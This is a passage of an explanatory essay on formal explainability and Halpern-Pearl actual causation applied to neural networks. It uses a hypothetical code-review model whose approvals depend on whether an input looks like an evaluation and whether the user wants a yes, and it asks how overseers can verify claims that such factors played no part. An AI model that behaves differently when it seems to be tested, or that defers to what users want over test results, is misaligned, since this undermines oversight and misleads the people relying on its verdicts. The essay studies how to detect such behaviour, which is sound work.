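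Checking duality can also reveal missed explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues use a small decision tree that predicts whether someone will read an article. The person skips long articles, reads short ones that start a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if they know the author. For a short article that starts a new thread by a known author, the paper gives "short and new" as the only abductive explanation. But "short and known author" also guarantees reading, since the person reads short follow-ups by known authors too. The contrastive explanations are {length} and {thread, author}, and their minimal hitting sets, {length, thread} and {length, author}, correspond to both abductive explanations. The second is easy to miss in the tree for the same reason that "T and S" is easy to miss in the code reviewer's rule.

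### Testing an exclusion claim

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that, by duality, a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. A feature that belongs to neither kind is irrelevant to the output. The exclusion claim "The user's wishes played no part in this approval" can therefore be true only if no abductive explanation contains S. It is false because {T, S} is an abductive explanation. The same claim about the look of an evaluation is false because {T, E} is also an abductive explanation.

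A single explanation can mislead here. The deletion algorithm may return {T, E}, which proves that the approval didn't need S, given T and E, but doesn't rule out another explanation that includes S. Tests that change one factor at a time can also mislead, because changing S alone or E alone leaves the approval in place. Only the contrastive explanation {S, E} shows that changing both can reverse the approval.

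Proving an exclusion claim requires ruling out every explanation that contains the feature. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) reports that algorithms can efficiently determine whether a feature is relevant when the classifier is written out as a truth table. But a truth table doubles in length with every yes-or-no feature added, so this helps only with small models.

Even a successful test applies to only one output. A reviewer might always approve a change if the tests pass (T) and, if they fail, approve it only when the input looks like an evaluation (E) and the user doesn't want a yes (S is false). For an input where T, S and E are all true, {T} is the only abductive explanation, so E is irrelevant to that approval. But E decides the outcome when the tests fail and the user doesn't want a yes. Claiming that a model never uses a feature would require showing that the feature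 is irrelevant to the output on every input in the domain.

### The cost of a proof

For networks with standard activation functions, checking whether a set of features is sufficient is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The deletion algorithm needs one such check per feature, or 784 checks for a standard image of a handwritten digit.

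The returned explanation is minimal in that no feature can be dropped, but a different set might be smaller. Finding the smallest set can take a number of checks that grows exponentially with the number of features.

Neural additive models are an exception. Their features do not interact, so Bassan and colleagues' 2026 method can measure how far each feature alone could push the total towards a different prediction. It then ranks the features by this measure and finds the smallest explanation. The number of checks this requires on the full model grows only logarithmically with the number of features. On a breast cancer dataset, the smallest explanations averaged 4 features and took 36 seconds, while the deletion algorithm working in a fixed order averaged nearly 17 features and took 635 seconds. On a home loan dataset, the new method reduced the average from 15.6 features to 5.6 but took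 about twice as long.

Another way to reduce the computation is to weaken the guarantee. Bassan and colleagues' 2025 paper mentions several methods that redefine sufficiency. Probabilistic versions, for example, require only that the output stays the same with at least a chosen probability when the other features vary at random.

A relaxed explanation can hide a feature that matters, as the code reviewer shows. Suppose all eight rows are equally likely and we require a probability of 75%. The model approves in three of the four rows where the tests pass, so {T} now qualifies. {S} also qualifies, because the model approves in three of the four rows where the user wants a yes. E no longer appears in any minimal set, although it determines whether the model follows the tests or the user. A relaxed explanation may be good enough for predicting typical outputs, but using it to test an exclusion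 claim could lead an overseer to rule out the very feature they are worried about.

### What researchers can compute now

Recent results differ widely in network size and in how far the free features may move. Many researchers let each free feature vary only within a small radius of its actual value, because this makes the proof easier. In the table, pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Source | Network | Features | How far free features may vary | Average explanation | Time per explanation |
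|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* | 273 to 1,121 parameters | 7 to 60 | full range | 20 features | under a second on average, with a contrastive explanation |
| Gomes and colleagues | 6 layers of 8 neurons | 784 pixels | full range | not reported | about 2 minutes |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | 2 hidden layers of 10 neurons | 784 pixels | 0.05 | 224 pixels | 14 seconds |
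| Bassan and colleagues, 2025 | about 400,000 weights | 784 pixels | 0.01 | 204 pixels | limit of 100 seconds |
| Bassan and colleagues, 2025 | about 4.2 million weights | 1,024 pixels | 0.001 | 308 pixels | limit of 1,000 seconds |

Bassan and colleagues explained the larger networks by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range that is certain to contain the original network's output, so any set of features sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a check fails, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. This reduced computing time by between 36% and 56%, though explaining a single traffic sign still took nearly three hours.

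*FAME* produced explanations for a small residual network (a design in which some connections skip layers) on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. A first pass freed only 5 or 6 of an image's 1,024 pixels from the explanation. Repeating the calculation on progressively narrower sets of inputs freed 476 on average and took about 32 minutes per image. More than half the image remained in the explanation, and because the verifier is incomplete, some of those pixels may be unnecessary.

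The radius strongly affects what these explanations mean. In Bassan and colleagues' experiments on digit images, the average explanation grew from 59 pixels to 219 as the radius rose from 0.007 to 0.012. An explanation at a radius of 0.01 shows that the prediction would stay the same if each of the remaining pixels became very slightly lighter or darker, not that those pixels could take any value. This is a useful fact about robustness, but it is much weaker than the claim that "because" seems to make.

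The same paper reports a small language experiment on classifying medical text for safety. Explanations had 7 features on average and took less than a second to compute. But the features were coordinates in a numerical encoding of the sentence, so they didn't correspond to particular words. The dataset was the only language dataset in the annual competition for neural network verifiers.

A model like our code reviewer would have billions of parameters, and Bassan and colleagues (2026) state that verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. The task is also harder than the table's eight rows make it look, because each row stands for an enormous number of different texts, such as all the ways an input could look like an evaluation. A proof would have to cover every one of these texts, and running the model once per row would only sample them.

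### Impossible inputs

Abductive explanations usually let each free feature vary independently. In *FAME*'s experiments, for instance, every free pixel can become lighter or darker regardless of its neighbours. Some of the resulting images would never occur in practice, but one of them can be enough to refute a guarantee. Explanations may therefore include features that matter only for inputs that would never occur.

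The usual reply is to add a domain constraint, a condition C that describes which inputs can occur:

∀x ∈ F: (C(x) and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ α) → κ(x) = c

Suppose that, outside evaluations, everyone who submits a change to the code reviewer wants it approved. This rules out the sixth and eighth rows. In the remaining rows, the model approves every change that passes its tests, so {T} becomes the only abductive explanation. The engineer's original report, "It approved the change because the tests passed", is then true even in its strongest sense.

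*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* cites several papers that add such constraints, including one that extracts them from data. The guarantee then holds only for inputs that satisfy the constraint. If a developer submits a change hoping that the reviewer will catch a mistake, the sixth row occurs after all, and the model rejects a change that passed its tests. A constraint learned from past data is especially risky when someone might construct unusual inputs on purpose. An overseer may then prefer the longer explanation that covers the supposedly impossible cases.

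The constraint also affects exclusion claims. Removing the two rows makes both S and E irrelevant to the approval, even though the model hasn't changed. Any report that the user's wishes played no part should therefore include the constraint.

### Long explanations and hidden steps

Many of these explanations are too long for a person to use. Explanations for the small networks in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* needed about 20 features on average, on datasets that averaged 27. Deleting features in a better order can shorten an explanation, and so can searching for the smallest sufficient set where that is feasible. But sometimes no short explanation exists, because the output depends on many features. An overseer who sees a long explanation can't immediately tell whether its length is due to the model, the deletion order or an imprecise verifier.

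A long explanation can still be meaningful. Bassan and colleagues compared their explanations of traffic sign images with human annotations of where each sign was. About 93% of the pixels in their explanations lay inside the annotated area, compared with 60% for Anchors. This suggests the verified explanations mostly picked out the sign rather than the background, at least for this network.

A more basic limitation is that abductive explanations depend only on inputs and outputs. Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same abductive explanations, however differently they work inside. For example, {T, S} would explain the approval even in a code reviewer that first checked how the input looked and then never consulted the user's wishes.

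A proof about inputs alone can't reveal which steps the network took to reach its answer. This hardly matters for predicting what the network will do, because the guarantee holds whichever steps it took. It matters more for finding the part of the network responsible for a behaviour. Researchers can apply the same kind of proof to internal components instead of input features, as work on verified circuits does.

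## Halpern-Pearl actual causes

The but-for test, which changes one factor and checks whether the outcome changes, finds no cause at all in two common situations.

The but-for test counts a factor as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails in cases of overdetermination, where two or more factors are present and each is enough for the outcome. Let O = A or B, with A and B both true. Turning off either one leaves O true because of the other. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives the example of a forest where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Either would have burned the forest down, so neither passes the test, but the fire obviously had a cause.

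The other is preemption, where one factor causes the outcome but a backup would have caused it if that factor had been absent. Suppose a primary part P produces the output O, and a backup B switches on only if P is off, so that B = not P and O = P or B. Turning P off then turns B on, and the output stays the same. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. Language models also contain backup components, so switching off the part that produced an output can leave the output unchanged.

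### The three clauses

Halpern and Pearl's solution is to hold some facts as they were while the candidate cause changes. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the current version. Let M be a causal model, u a context, X a set of variables with actual values x, and φ the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** X = x and φ both happened. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ, where ⊨ means "makes true".
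- **AC2:** There are other values x′ for X, and a set of variables W with actual values w, such that changing X to x′ while holding W at w prevents the outcome: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- **AC3:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 excludes causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

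In the preemption case, we hold B at its actual value, which is off, and turn P off. Nothing then produces the output, so P is an actual cause. Suzy's throw is a cause for the same reason, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws. The two throws together aren't a cause either, because Suzy's throw alone meets AC2, so AC3 excludes the larger set.

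In the overdetermination case, if B is held at its actual value, "true", changing A leaves O true. Only changing both A and B makes O false, so they are a joint cause, and each is what Halpern calls part of a cause. If the equation were O = A and B, each would be a cause by itself. Halpern thinks that distinguishing these two structures is arguably an advantage of his definition.

Which events count as causes depends on which variables the model includes. If it includes only the two throws and the bottle, its equation has the same form as the forest fire's, and the throws are a joint cause. For Suzy's throw alone to be the cause, the model must also include a variable for whose rock hit. Halpern gives a more extreme example by adding one variable to the forest fire model, "the match burns the forest without lightning". The forest still burns in the same circumstances as before, but if we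 hold the new variable at its actual value, false, removing the lightning prevents the fire. Lightning is now a cause by itself, and the match isn't part of any cause. Halpern defends this result by arguing that a modeller who adds such a variable cares specifically about whether lightning was responsible. An overseer may be less comfortable with it, since a developer could choose the variables that give the answer they prefer.

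### Three versions and no proof

Halpern and Pearl's original 2001 definition allowed W to take values that it never had. To show that the match caused the fire, one could suppose that there was no lightning. This freedom would also have made Billy's throw a cause, so they added a second requirement. With X at its actual value and W at its supposed values, the outcome must still occur, even if we reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement because, if we suppose that Suzy didn't throw but keep the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, the bottle stays whole.

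A counterexample led to an update of the definition in 2005. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner with another gun. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because the loading would have mattered if B had shot and C hadn't. The updated definition requires that, with the gun loaded, the prisoner would still die if we made only some of these changes. If we change only C's action, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause.

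The 2015 version allows only actual values for W, which makes the extra requirement unnecessary.

| Case | Original (2001) | Updated (2005) | Modified (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match and lightning, either one enough | each is a cause | each is a cause | joint cause |
| Suzy's rock hits before Billy's can | Suzy's throw | Suzy's throw | Suzy's throw |
| A loads a gun that B never fires | A's loading is a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
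| Votes for the loser in a 17–2 win, with a third candidate who gets no votes | causes of the win | causes of the win | not causes |

All three versions accept every but-for cause. Halpern also proved that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under the other two, so the newest version is the strictest.

Halpern would have liked to prove that one version of the definition is right, but he writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue this, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. A proof would need an agreed standard for the definition to meet. Researchers instead test definitions against their intuitions about examples, and these intuitions can be unclear. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river where 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 version, only the larger polluter is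 a cause. The law would typically hold the smaller one partly responsible too, and Halpern says it isn't clear what the right answer is.

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the 2015 version gets a similar case wrong. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full one, and he dies. Bob would have lived if Julie had given him nothing, so under the 2015 version Julie is a cause by herself and Jane isn't part of any cause. But if Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, Jane would be part of a joint cause. Jane would also be part of one if two other people had replaced Julie and each given Bob 99% of a lethal dose, even though her share of the poison would then be smaller.

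Dyrkolbotn's remedy is the principle that "preemption requires proof", which means we should dismiss a potential cause only if a variable in the model shows that something blocked it. The variable for Billy's rock shows this. No variable shows that Julie's poison blocked Jane's, so Jane's poison remains a potential cause.

This objection matters for neural networks, which add up contributions from many components. Under the 2015 definition, a component that pushed towards an output may not count as a cause because another component pushed harder. Showing that a component was not an actual cause therefore doesn't show that it contributed nothing, and an overseer who wants to rule a component out may need the stronger claim.

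### Same equations, different verdicts

If a definition of causation depends only on equations, two cases with matching equations must have matching causes, but people sometimes judge such cases differently. In an example that Halpern discusses in his 2008 paper, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, puts in an antidote, and the victim survives. The equation for survival has the same form as the one for the forest fire, because the victim survives if the assassin adds no poison or the bodyguard adds the antidote. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival, but it is a cause under the 2005 version of the definition and part of a joint cause under the 2015 version.

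Preemption resembles a case in which an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. The train takes the left-hand track exactly when the engineer doesn't flip the switch, just as B is on exactly when P is off. If we hold fixed that the train is not on the left-hand track, flipping the switch counts as a cause of its arrival. This seems wrong, although the same reasoning seemed right for P.

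Halpern's reply is that causal judgements also depend on what is normal. He cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that people tend to undo an event in imagination by changing its exceptional features and not its routine ones. He therefore gives every possible world, meaning every full assignment of values to the variables, a rank κ, with higher numbers for less normal worlds. A world in which X = x′ and W = w can then support a causal claim only if

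κ(that world) ≤ κ(the actual world)

This can exclude the antidote, because somebody poisons the coffee in the supporting world. It can also exclude the railway switch, because the train takes neither track in its supporting world.

The drawback is that someone has to say what is normal, and small differences in the ranking can change the verdict, as Halpern's own example shows. He gives rank 0 to coffee with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to coffee with one of them, and rank 2 to coffee with both. He concludes that the antidote is not a cause, but his ranks imply that it is. Poison without antidote has rank 1, the same as the actual world of antidote without poison, so the normality condition is met.

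To avoid this, either the ranking must treat poisoning as less normal than adding an antidote, or the definition must require the supporting world to be strictly more normal than the actual one. Halpern considered the strict rule but rejected it because, if all voting patterns are equally normal, it would make no voter a cause of a 6–5 election result. In 2015 he suggested that the two worlds in the antidote example are arguably incomparable, which also excludes the antidote as a cause.

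Deciding what is normal is even harder inside a network. P counts as a cause because of a world in which both P and its backup are off, but the intact system never reaches that world. Dyrkolbotn makes the same complaint about Suzy and Billy, since Billy's rock can't miss an unbroken bottle in that model. A ranking that excludes the railway switch because its supporting world is impossible would exclude P for the same reason. To count P as a cause but not the switch, we would have to judge that a backup that fails to start is more normal than a train that takes neither track.

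### The verdict on the code reviewer

In the first row of the code reviewer's table, the tests pass (T), the user wants a yes (S), the input looks like an evaluation (E), and the model approves. T is an actual cause by itself, because changing it alone gives the third row, where the model rejects. The model still approves if only S or only E changes. Changing both gives the sixth row, where the model rejects, so S and E are a joint cause. Holding other inputs at their actual values doesn't affect these results, because none of the three inputs depends on the others.

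This treats the model as a single equation. Suppose instead that the network has two internal routes, which we can add as variables:

- Test route = E and T
- User route = not-E and S
- Approve = test route or user route

In the first row, the test route is open and the user route is closed. If we hold the user route closed and make E false, the test route closes too and the model rejects, so E is now a cause by itself. S is no longer part of any cause, because AC3 excludes the joint cause that contained it.

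| Definition | T | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Original and updated, inputs only | cause | cause | cause |
| Modified, inputs only | cause | part of a joint cause | part of a joint cause |
| Modified, with the two routes | cause | cause | not a cause |

If the network instead checked all three pairs in parallel, changing E while holding the user route closed would leave the third route, "T and S", open, so S and E would remain a joint cause. The two networks give the same answer to every input, but the claim "the user's wishes played no part" is true only of the first.

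Halpern's 2008 paper reaches a similar result for the NESS test. He objects that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined. His example is Wright's story of Victoria, who drinks poisoned tea but is shot dead before the poison acts. Poisoning the tea and drinking it guarantee death, so the poisoning seems to pass the test. Halpern requires the guarantee to still hold when we add any other facts about what happened, such as that Victoria did not die from the poison. In the two-route network, "T and S" no longer guarantees approval once we add that the user route was closed, so S fails this version of the NESS test too.

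The verdict on S depends on which worlds we count as normal. E is a cause by itself only if we accept a world where the input looks real, the user wants a yes, and the user route still stays closed, which is like the train that takes neither track. If we reject that world as too abnormal, E is no longer a cause by itself, S and E are a joint cause again, and the exclusion claim becomes false. A normality ranking can also remove the joint cause. For example, a developer might insist that users almost always want approval, which could make the sixth row less normal than the first. The overseer would then need to check the ranking as carefully as the experiment.

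All these verdicts concern a single context. Halpern has a separate definition of explanation, which covers a set of contexts.

### Computing actual causes for networks

Halpern showed that deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete. Checking whether a proposed change and a proposed W work is easy, but finding them can be slow.

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, developed a method that finds every minimal cause of a network's prediction. They assume that the input features are yes-or-no variables and that someone has supplied a causal model of how the features depend on each other.

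Their example is a network that estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default, where a score of 0.5 or more counts as high risk. One applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no unsecured exposure and no guarantor, and scores 0.66. Changing the high expenses lowers the score to 0.41, so they are a cause of the high-risk result. Changing only the negative cashflow isn't enough, because the model's equations then give the applicant unsecured exposure, which keeps the score at or above 0.5. But if we also hold unsecured exposure at its actual value, the score falls below 0.5, so negative cashflow is a cause too.

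A brute-force search would give every variable one of three roles: it changes as part of the candidate cause, it stays at its actual value, or it follows its equation. With 28 variables, this gives about 23 trillion combinations. Strobel and colleagues use a technique called branch and bound to avoid trying them all:

1. Take candidate causes in order of size, and skip any that contain a cause already found. This enforces AC3.
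2. Change the candidate's values and leave the roles of all other variables undecided.
3. Calculate a range that contains every output these undecided roles could produce, using the same interval arithmetic as a neural network verifier.
4. If the whole range preserves the prediction, discard the branch. If the whole range changes it, the candidate is a cause.
5. If the range is inconclusive, pick an undecided variable and split the problem in two, with the variable held fixed in one half and following its equation in the other.

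The method finished every run with up to 28 variables within a 180-second limit, while brute force did so only up to 20 variables. At 34 variables, every run timed out. In tests with 10 variables, increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units hardly affected the time, so the number of variables seems to matter much more than network size.

Of the 115 completed runs, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, and nearly 30% had at least 15. An engineer who reports "the cause" of a prediction may therefore be reporting one of many. About 40% of the causes contained more than eight variables. Another 18.3% of runs had no cause, because no combination of changes moved the output far enough to count as a different outcome.

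Strobel and colleagues also tested what happens when a method ignores dependencies between features. They trained a network to flag possible errors in households' benefits from SNAP, the main US food-assistance programme. Ten of the network's 20 features follow from the other ten under federal rules. For example, whether a household has an elderly or disabled member follows from two simpler facts. Across 11 household profiles, the median number of causes was 23 when the method accounted for these dependencies and 50 when it ignored them. Of the 1,118 causes found when it ignored them, 14.9% were spurious.

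"Spurious" here means that the change no longer altered the prediction once the dependent features updated to match. These sets still satisfy AC2, which allows us to hold every other feature at its actual value and so reproduce the input that altered the prediction. The 14.9% therefore measures how often a reported change would fail in practice, which is arguably what a caseworker wants to know. The figure comes from one simplified model of the rules and a weak predictor, which was right 62.8% of the time, when always giving the more common answer would have been right 60.3% of the time.

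The method models the network as a single equation from features to output, so it never identifies an internal component as a cause. The definition allows components as variables, but even a small network has far more than 28 of them.

### A graded version

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. Its first example is a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else without a check. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, because the bank would also have rejected a man with her credit, and it would have rejected her even if her credit were good. Halpern's definition counts her gender as a cause because it lets us hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check.

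In a version with chance, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men. To score a factor, the method repeatedly samples the chance events, a set of candidate causes that includes the factor, and a set of other variables to hold at their actual values. For each sample, it runs the model twice, once with the candidates at their actual values and once with them changed. The sample counts towards the score if the rejection occurs in the first run but not in the second. AC2 is met if any set of held variables reveals a dependence, while the score reflects how often the sampled sets do.

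Alice's gender gets a score of 0.263 and her credit gets 0.199. Her credit still has a substantial score because the bank might have checked it. If the method never holds anything fixed, the order reverses, and gender gets 0.210 and credit 0.240.

Sampling also makes larger models feasible. With a one-hour limit on inexpensive hardware, exact enumeration timed out at 17 variables, while the sampled version reached its limit between 73 and 145, depending on the test. At 89 variables, it still identified 85% of causes correctly. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a factor's true score is positive exactly when the factor is an actual cause in Halpern's sense.

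The analyst has to choose how likely each set of variables is to be sampled, which alternative values to try and how to score the results. Urbaniak and colleagues suggest giving little weight to freak circumstances, such as a dropped match setting light to a passing squirrel, which then starts a fire at a distant petrol station. These weights partly serve the same purpose as a normality ranking, and an overseer could dispute them for the same reasons.

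An estimated score of zero is also weak evidence for an exclusion claim. If a factor's influence shows only when a rare set of variables is held fixed, the sample may miss that set. In the worst case, finding it by sampling can take as long as checking every set.

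## Where the four notions agree and where they differ

An actual cause is specific to a single run, so an overseer can't predict from it alone what the model will do with the next input. An abductive explanation covers every input in a domain but doesn't describe what happened inside the model. Halpern's definition of a sufficient cause requires both a guarantee across inputs and a link to the particular run.

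### Sufficient causes and explanations

As Chockler and Halpern state the definition, X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in a context u if it meets four conditions:

- **SC1:** X = x and φ both happened.
- **SC2:** At least one fact in X = x is part of an actual cause of φ in u.
- **SC3:** Setting X to x brings about φ in every context: (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for all u′.
- **SC4:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of X meets SC1 to SC3.

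SC2 is lenient because the actual cause may include facts outside X. Chockler and Halpern give the example of three people, A, B and C, who can each vote for a candidate or abstain. One vote is enough to win, and A and C vote. A's vote guarantees the win, but the candidate would have won without it, so only the two votes together are an actual cause. A's vote satisfies SC2 because it is part of that joint cause. If X had to contain the whole actual cause, the only explanation valid in every context would be that all three voted, which Chockler and Halpern find counterintuitive.

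Halpern defines an explanation relative to a set of contexts K, which plays the role of the domain. X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K if setting X to x brings about φ in every context in K, and SC2 holds in every context in K where X = x and φ are both true. There must be at least one such context, and X must again be minimal.

### When a guarantee is enough

Checking SC2 means searching for actual causes, which can be slow. Chockler and Halpern's Theorem 1 shows when we can skip this step. It applies to a set of inputs that meets four conditions:

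- No input influences another.
- The context can set the inputs to any combination of values.
- The inputs include everything that the outcome directly depends on.
- Some combination of inputs prevents the outcome.

For any X chosen from these inputs, SC2 then follows from the other three clauses.

If we model the code reviewer as a single equation, it meets all four conditions, so we can follow the proof with {T, E}. Any smallest change to the inputs that turns the approval into a rejection must change at least one of T and E, because together they guarantee approval if neither changes. Such a change is also an actual cause, so T or E is part of an actual cause, as SC2 requires.

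Without SC2, the remaining conditions define a minimal set of actual input values that guarantees the output whatever the other input values are, which is an abductive explanation. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) proves this equivalence and a matching one for contrastive explanations.

If no input in a model influences another, the actual causes under the 2015 definition are exactly the contrastive explanations. This follows from clauses AC2 and AC3. AC2 allows us to change X while holding other variables at their actual values. Since no input influences another, the inputs outside X keep their actual values whether we hold them or not. AC2 then requires only that changing only the inputs in X can change the output. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs with this property, and AC3 requires the same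 minimality.

By duality, the same factors appear in abductive and contrastive explanations, so a factor belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it is part of an actual cause. An overseer who asks only about independent inputs will therefore reach the same conclusion under either definition about whether a factor played any part.

The agreement depends on an exact guarantee over all inputs. Kelly and Chockler's tool ReX finds small sets of pixels that are enough for a classification when the rest of the image is masked. On one standard network, these sets covered about 4% of an image on average, and ReX took about 6 seconds per image. But in a picture of a ladybug, revealing at most 20 more pixels changed the label to "adolescent newt". ReX tests only some of the possible masked images, so the equivalence with abductive explanations doesn't extend to the sets it reports.

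The notions also disagree when a guarantee holds only with high probability, because a fact that is nearly sufficient for an output may almost never make a difference to it. Chockler and Halpern describe an artificial classifier, illustrated here with 21 pixels, each 0 or 1. It outputs a certain label if the last 20 pixels contain an even number of 0s, unless all 21 pixels are 1. If that number is even in 90% of images, setting the first pixel to 0 produces the label 90% of the time. But the first pixel is part of an actual cause of the label only if all the others are 1. If all the even patterns are equally likely, this happens in about one in 500,000 of the images that have the label and a first pixel of 0.

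### Where the match breaks

Chockler and Halpern use an example to show why the inputs must not influence one another. Let A = B, and let C = A or (not A and B), which simplifies to A or B. All three are true. A guarantees C in every context and is minimal because it is a single fact, so it meets SC1, SC3 and SC4.

But A is not part of any actual cause. Making A false leaves B true, so C stays true. Making B false also makes A false, so C becomes false. B is therefore an actual cause by itself, and AC3 rules out A and B as a joint cause. So A fails SC2, even though it guarantees the outcome.

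Not everyone accepts this verdict on A. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) discusses an objection from Rosenberg and Glymour's *Review of Joseph Halpern, Actual Causality* (2018). In their example, the leader of an obedient gang orders the members to join in shooting a victim, and any one shot would have been enough to kill. Under the 2015 definition, only the leader is a cause of the death, which Rosenberg and Glymour call morally intolerable. Beckers notes that the two earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions count the members as causes.

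Steps in a model's written reasoning can be in the same position as A. Suppose the code reviewer writes "the tests pass" whenever they do, and approves if either the test results or that sentence supports approval. Inserting the sentence would lead to approval even if the tests had failed. But under the 2015 definition, the sentence is not part of any cause of the actual approval, because the test results produced the sentence and are a cause by themselves.

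The match also fails for internal activations, because earlier activations determine later ones. Activations within a single layer come closer to meeting the conditions, because they don't influence one another. But the input determines them all, so many combinations never occur unless a researcher forces them. The test for an actual cause may rely on these forced combinations, which a guarantee over all inputs doesn't cover.

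Dependence between variables can also produce an actual cause that isn't a contrastive explanation. Chockler and Halpern describe two powered pixels, coupled so that lighting the first turns the second off. A classifier outputs "active" if either is lit. Cutting power to the first pixel lets the second light up, so the output stays the same. But if we hold the second pixel off, as it actually was, cutting power to the first changes the output, so powering the first pixel is an actual cause, just as Suzy's throw was.

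### The verdicts side by side

The table below shows the results for the first row of the code reviewer's table, where T, S and E are all true. Braces mark facts that qualify as a set under a notion. In the last column, the domain contains only inputs that look like evaluations, but a researcher may still intervene to make E false.

| Notion | All inputs | Apparent evaluations only |
|---|---|---|
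| Abductive explanations (minimal sufficient conditions that were met) | {T, E} and {T, S} | {T} |
| NESS test (parts of those conditions) | T, E and S | T |
| Mackie's four claims, all three conditions listed | T | T |
| Contrastive explanations | {T} and {S, E} | {T} |
| Actual causes (2015), inputs only | {T} and {S, E} | {T} and {S, E} |
| Actual causes (2015), with the two routes | {T} and {E} | {T} and {E} |
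| Halpern's explanations, with or without the routes | {T, E} and {T, S} | {T} |

All of them report T. Mackie's account leaves out E and S because of the no-rival clause.

Abductive explanations and Halpern's explanations shrink to {T} in the last column because they require a guarantee only for inputs in the domain, and passing tests guarantee approval in every apparent evaluation. The NESS test gives the same result because it identifies the necessary parts of those guarantees.

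{S, E} is no longer a contrastive explanation in the smaller domain, because reversing the approval that way requires making E false, and E is true of every input there. It remains an actual cause because AC2 allows any value a variable can take, even one that no input in the domain has. A developer who has studied only apparent evaluations could therefore correctly report {T} as the only contrastive explanation, even though the look of the input was part of an actual cause.

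Adding the two routes changes the actual causes because AC2 can then hold the user route closed, which makes E a cause by itself.

In the network with two routes, {T, S} is still an explanation under Halpern's definition, although S is not part of any actual cause there. SC2 requires only one member of the set to be part of an actual cause, and T meets that requirement. A factor can therefore appear in one of Halpern's explanations without having contributed to the output, so an overseer can't use these explanations to judge factors one by one.

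### Joining sufficiency and difference-making

Beckers proved in 2021 that the 2015 definition of an actual cause is a version of the NESS test in which a set of facts is sufficient if setting them produces the outcome in the actual context, with nothing else disturbed. For an abductive explanation, the outcome must follow on every input. Much of the difference between the notions is therefore in how strong a guarantee they require. Two of Beckers's own definitions require a stronger guarantee than the 2015 definition does, and also require the cause to make some difference.

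*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) defines a fact as a cause of an outcome if two conditions hold. First, a chain of steps leads from the fact to the outcome, with each step a necessary part of a sufficient set for the next. Second, the fact has some other possible value from which neither that chain nor any part of it would have led to the same outcome.

Comparing causal chains handles preemption without anyone having to choose which facts to hold fixed. In one of Beckers's examples, a trainee assassin shoots a victim, and a supervisor would have fired if the trainee hadn't. The trainee's shot leads directly to the death, while not shooting would have led to it through the supervisor. Because these chains differ, the shot is a cause.

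If we apply the definition to the code reviewer's inputs alone, T and S are causes and E is not. If E had been false, it would have combined with S to produce approval in the same single step, so E doesn't make the kind of difference the definition requires. S counts as a cause because it completes "T and S", and its absence would not have helped bring about approval. If we also include the two routes, S is no longer a cause, but E becomes one, because making E false would have led to approval by a different route. An overseer who uses the definition therefore still has to know how the network works inside.

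A more serious objection is that, as Beckers proves, a fact can count as one of these causes even if no intervention on the other variables makes the outcome depend on it. In the proof's example, a researcher could confirm each link in the chain separately but could never change the outcome by changing the supposed cause. Researchers who identify causes by switching components off would probably be reluctant to call such a fact a cause.

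Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, aims instead at explanations that people can act on. Such an explanation names some facts and the intermediate steps that must be left alone. The facts must guarantee both those steps and the outcome, whatever happens to all other variables. In Beckers's loan example, an applicant's income and initial deposit determine their savings, and the bank bases its decision on income and savings. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 gets the loan, but not if they first spend 20,000 of their savings. The explanation must therefore include the condition that the savings stay untouched.

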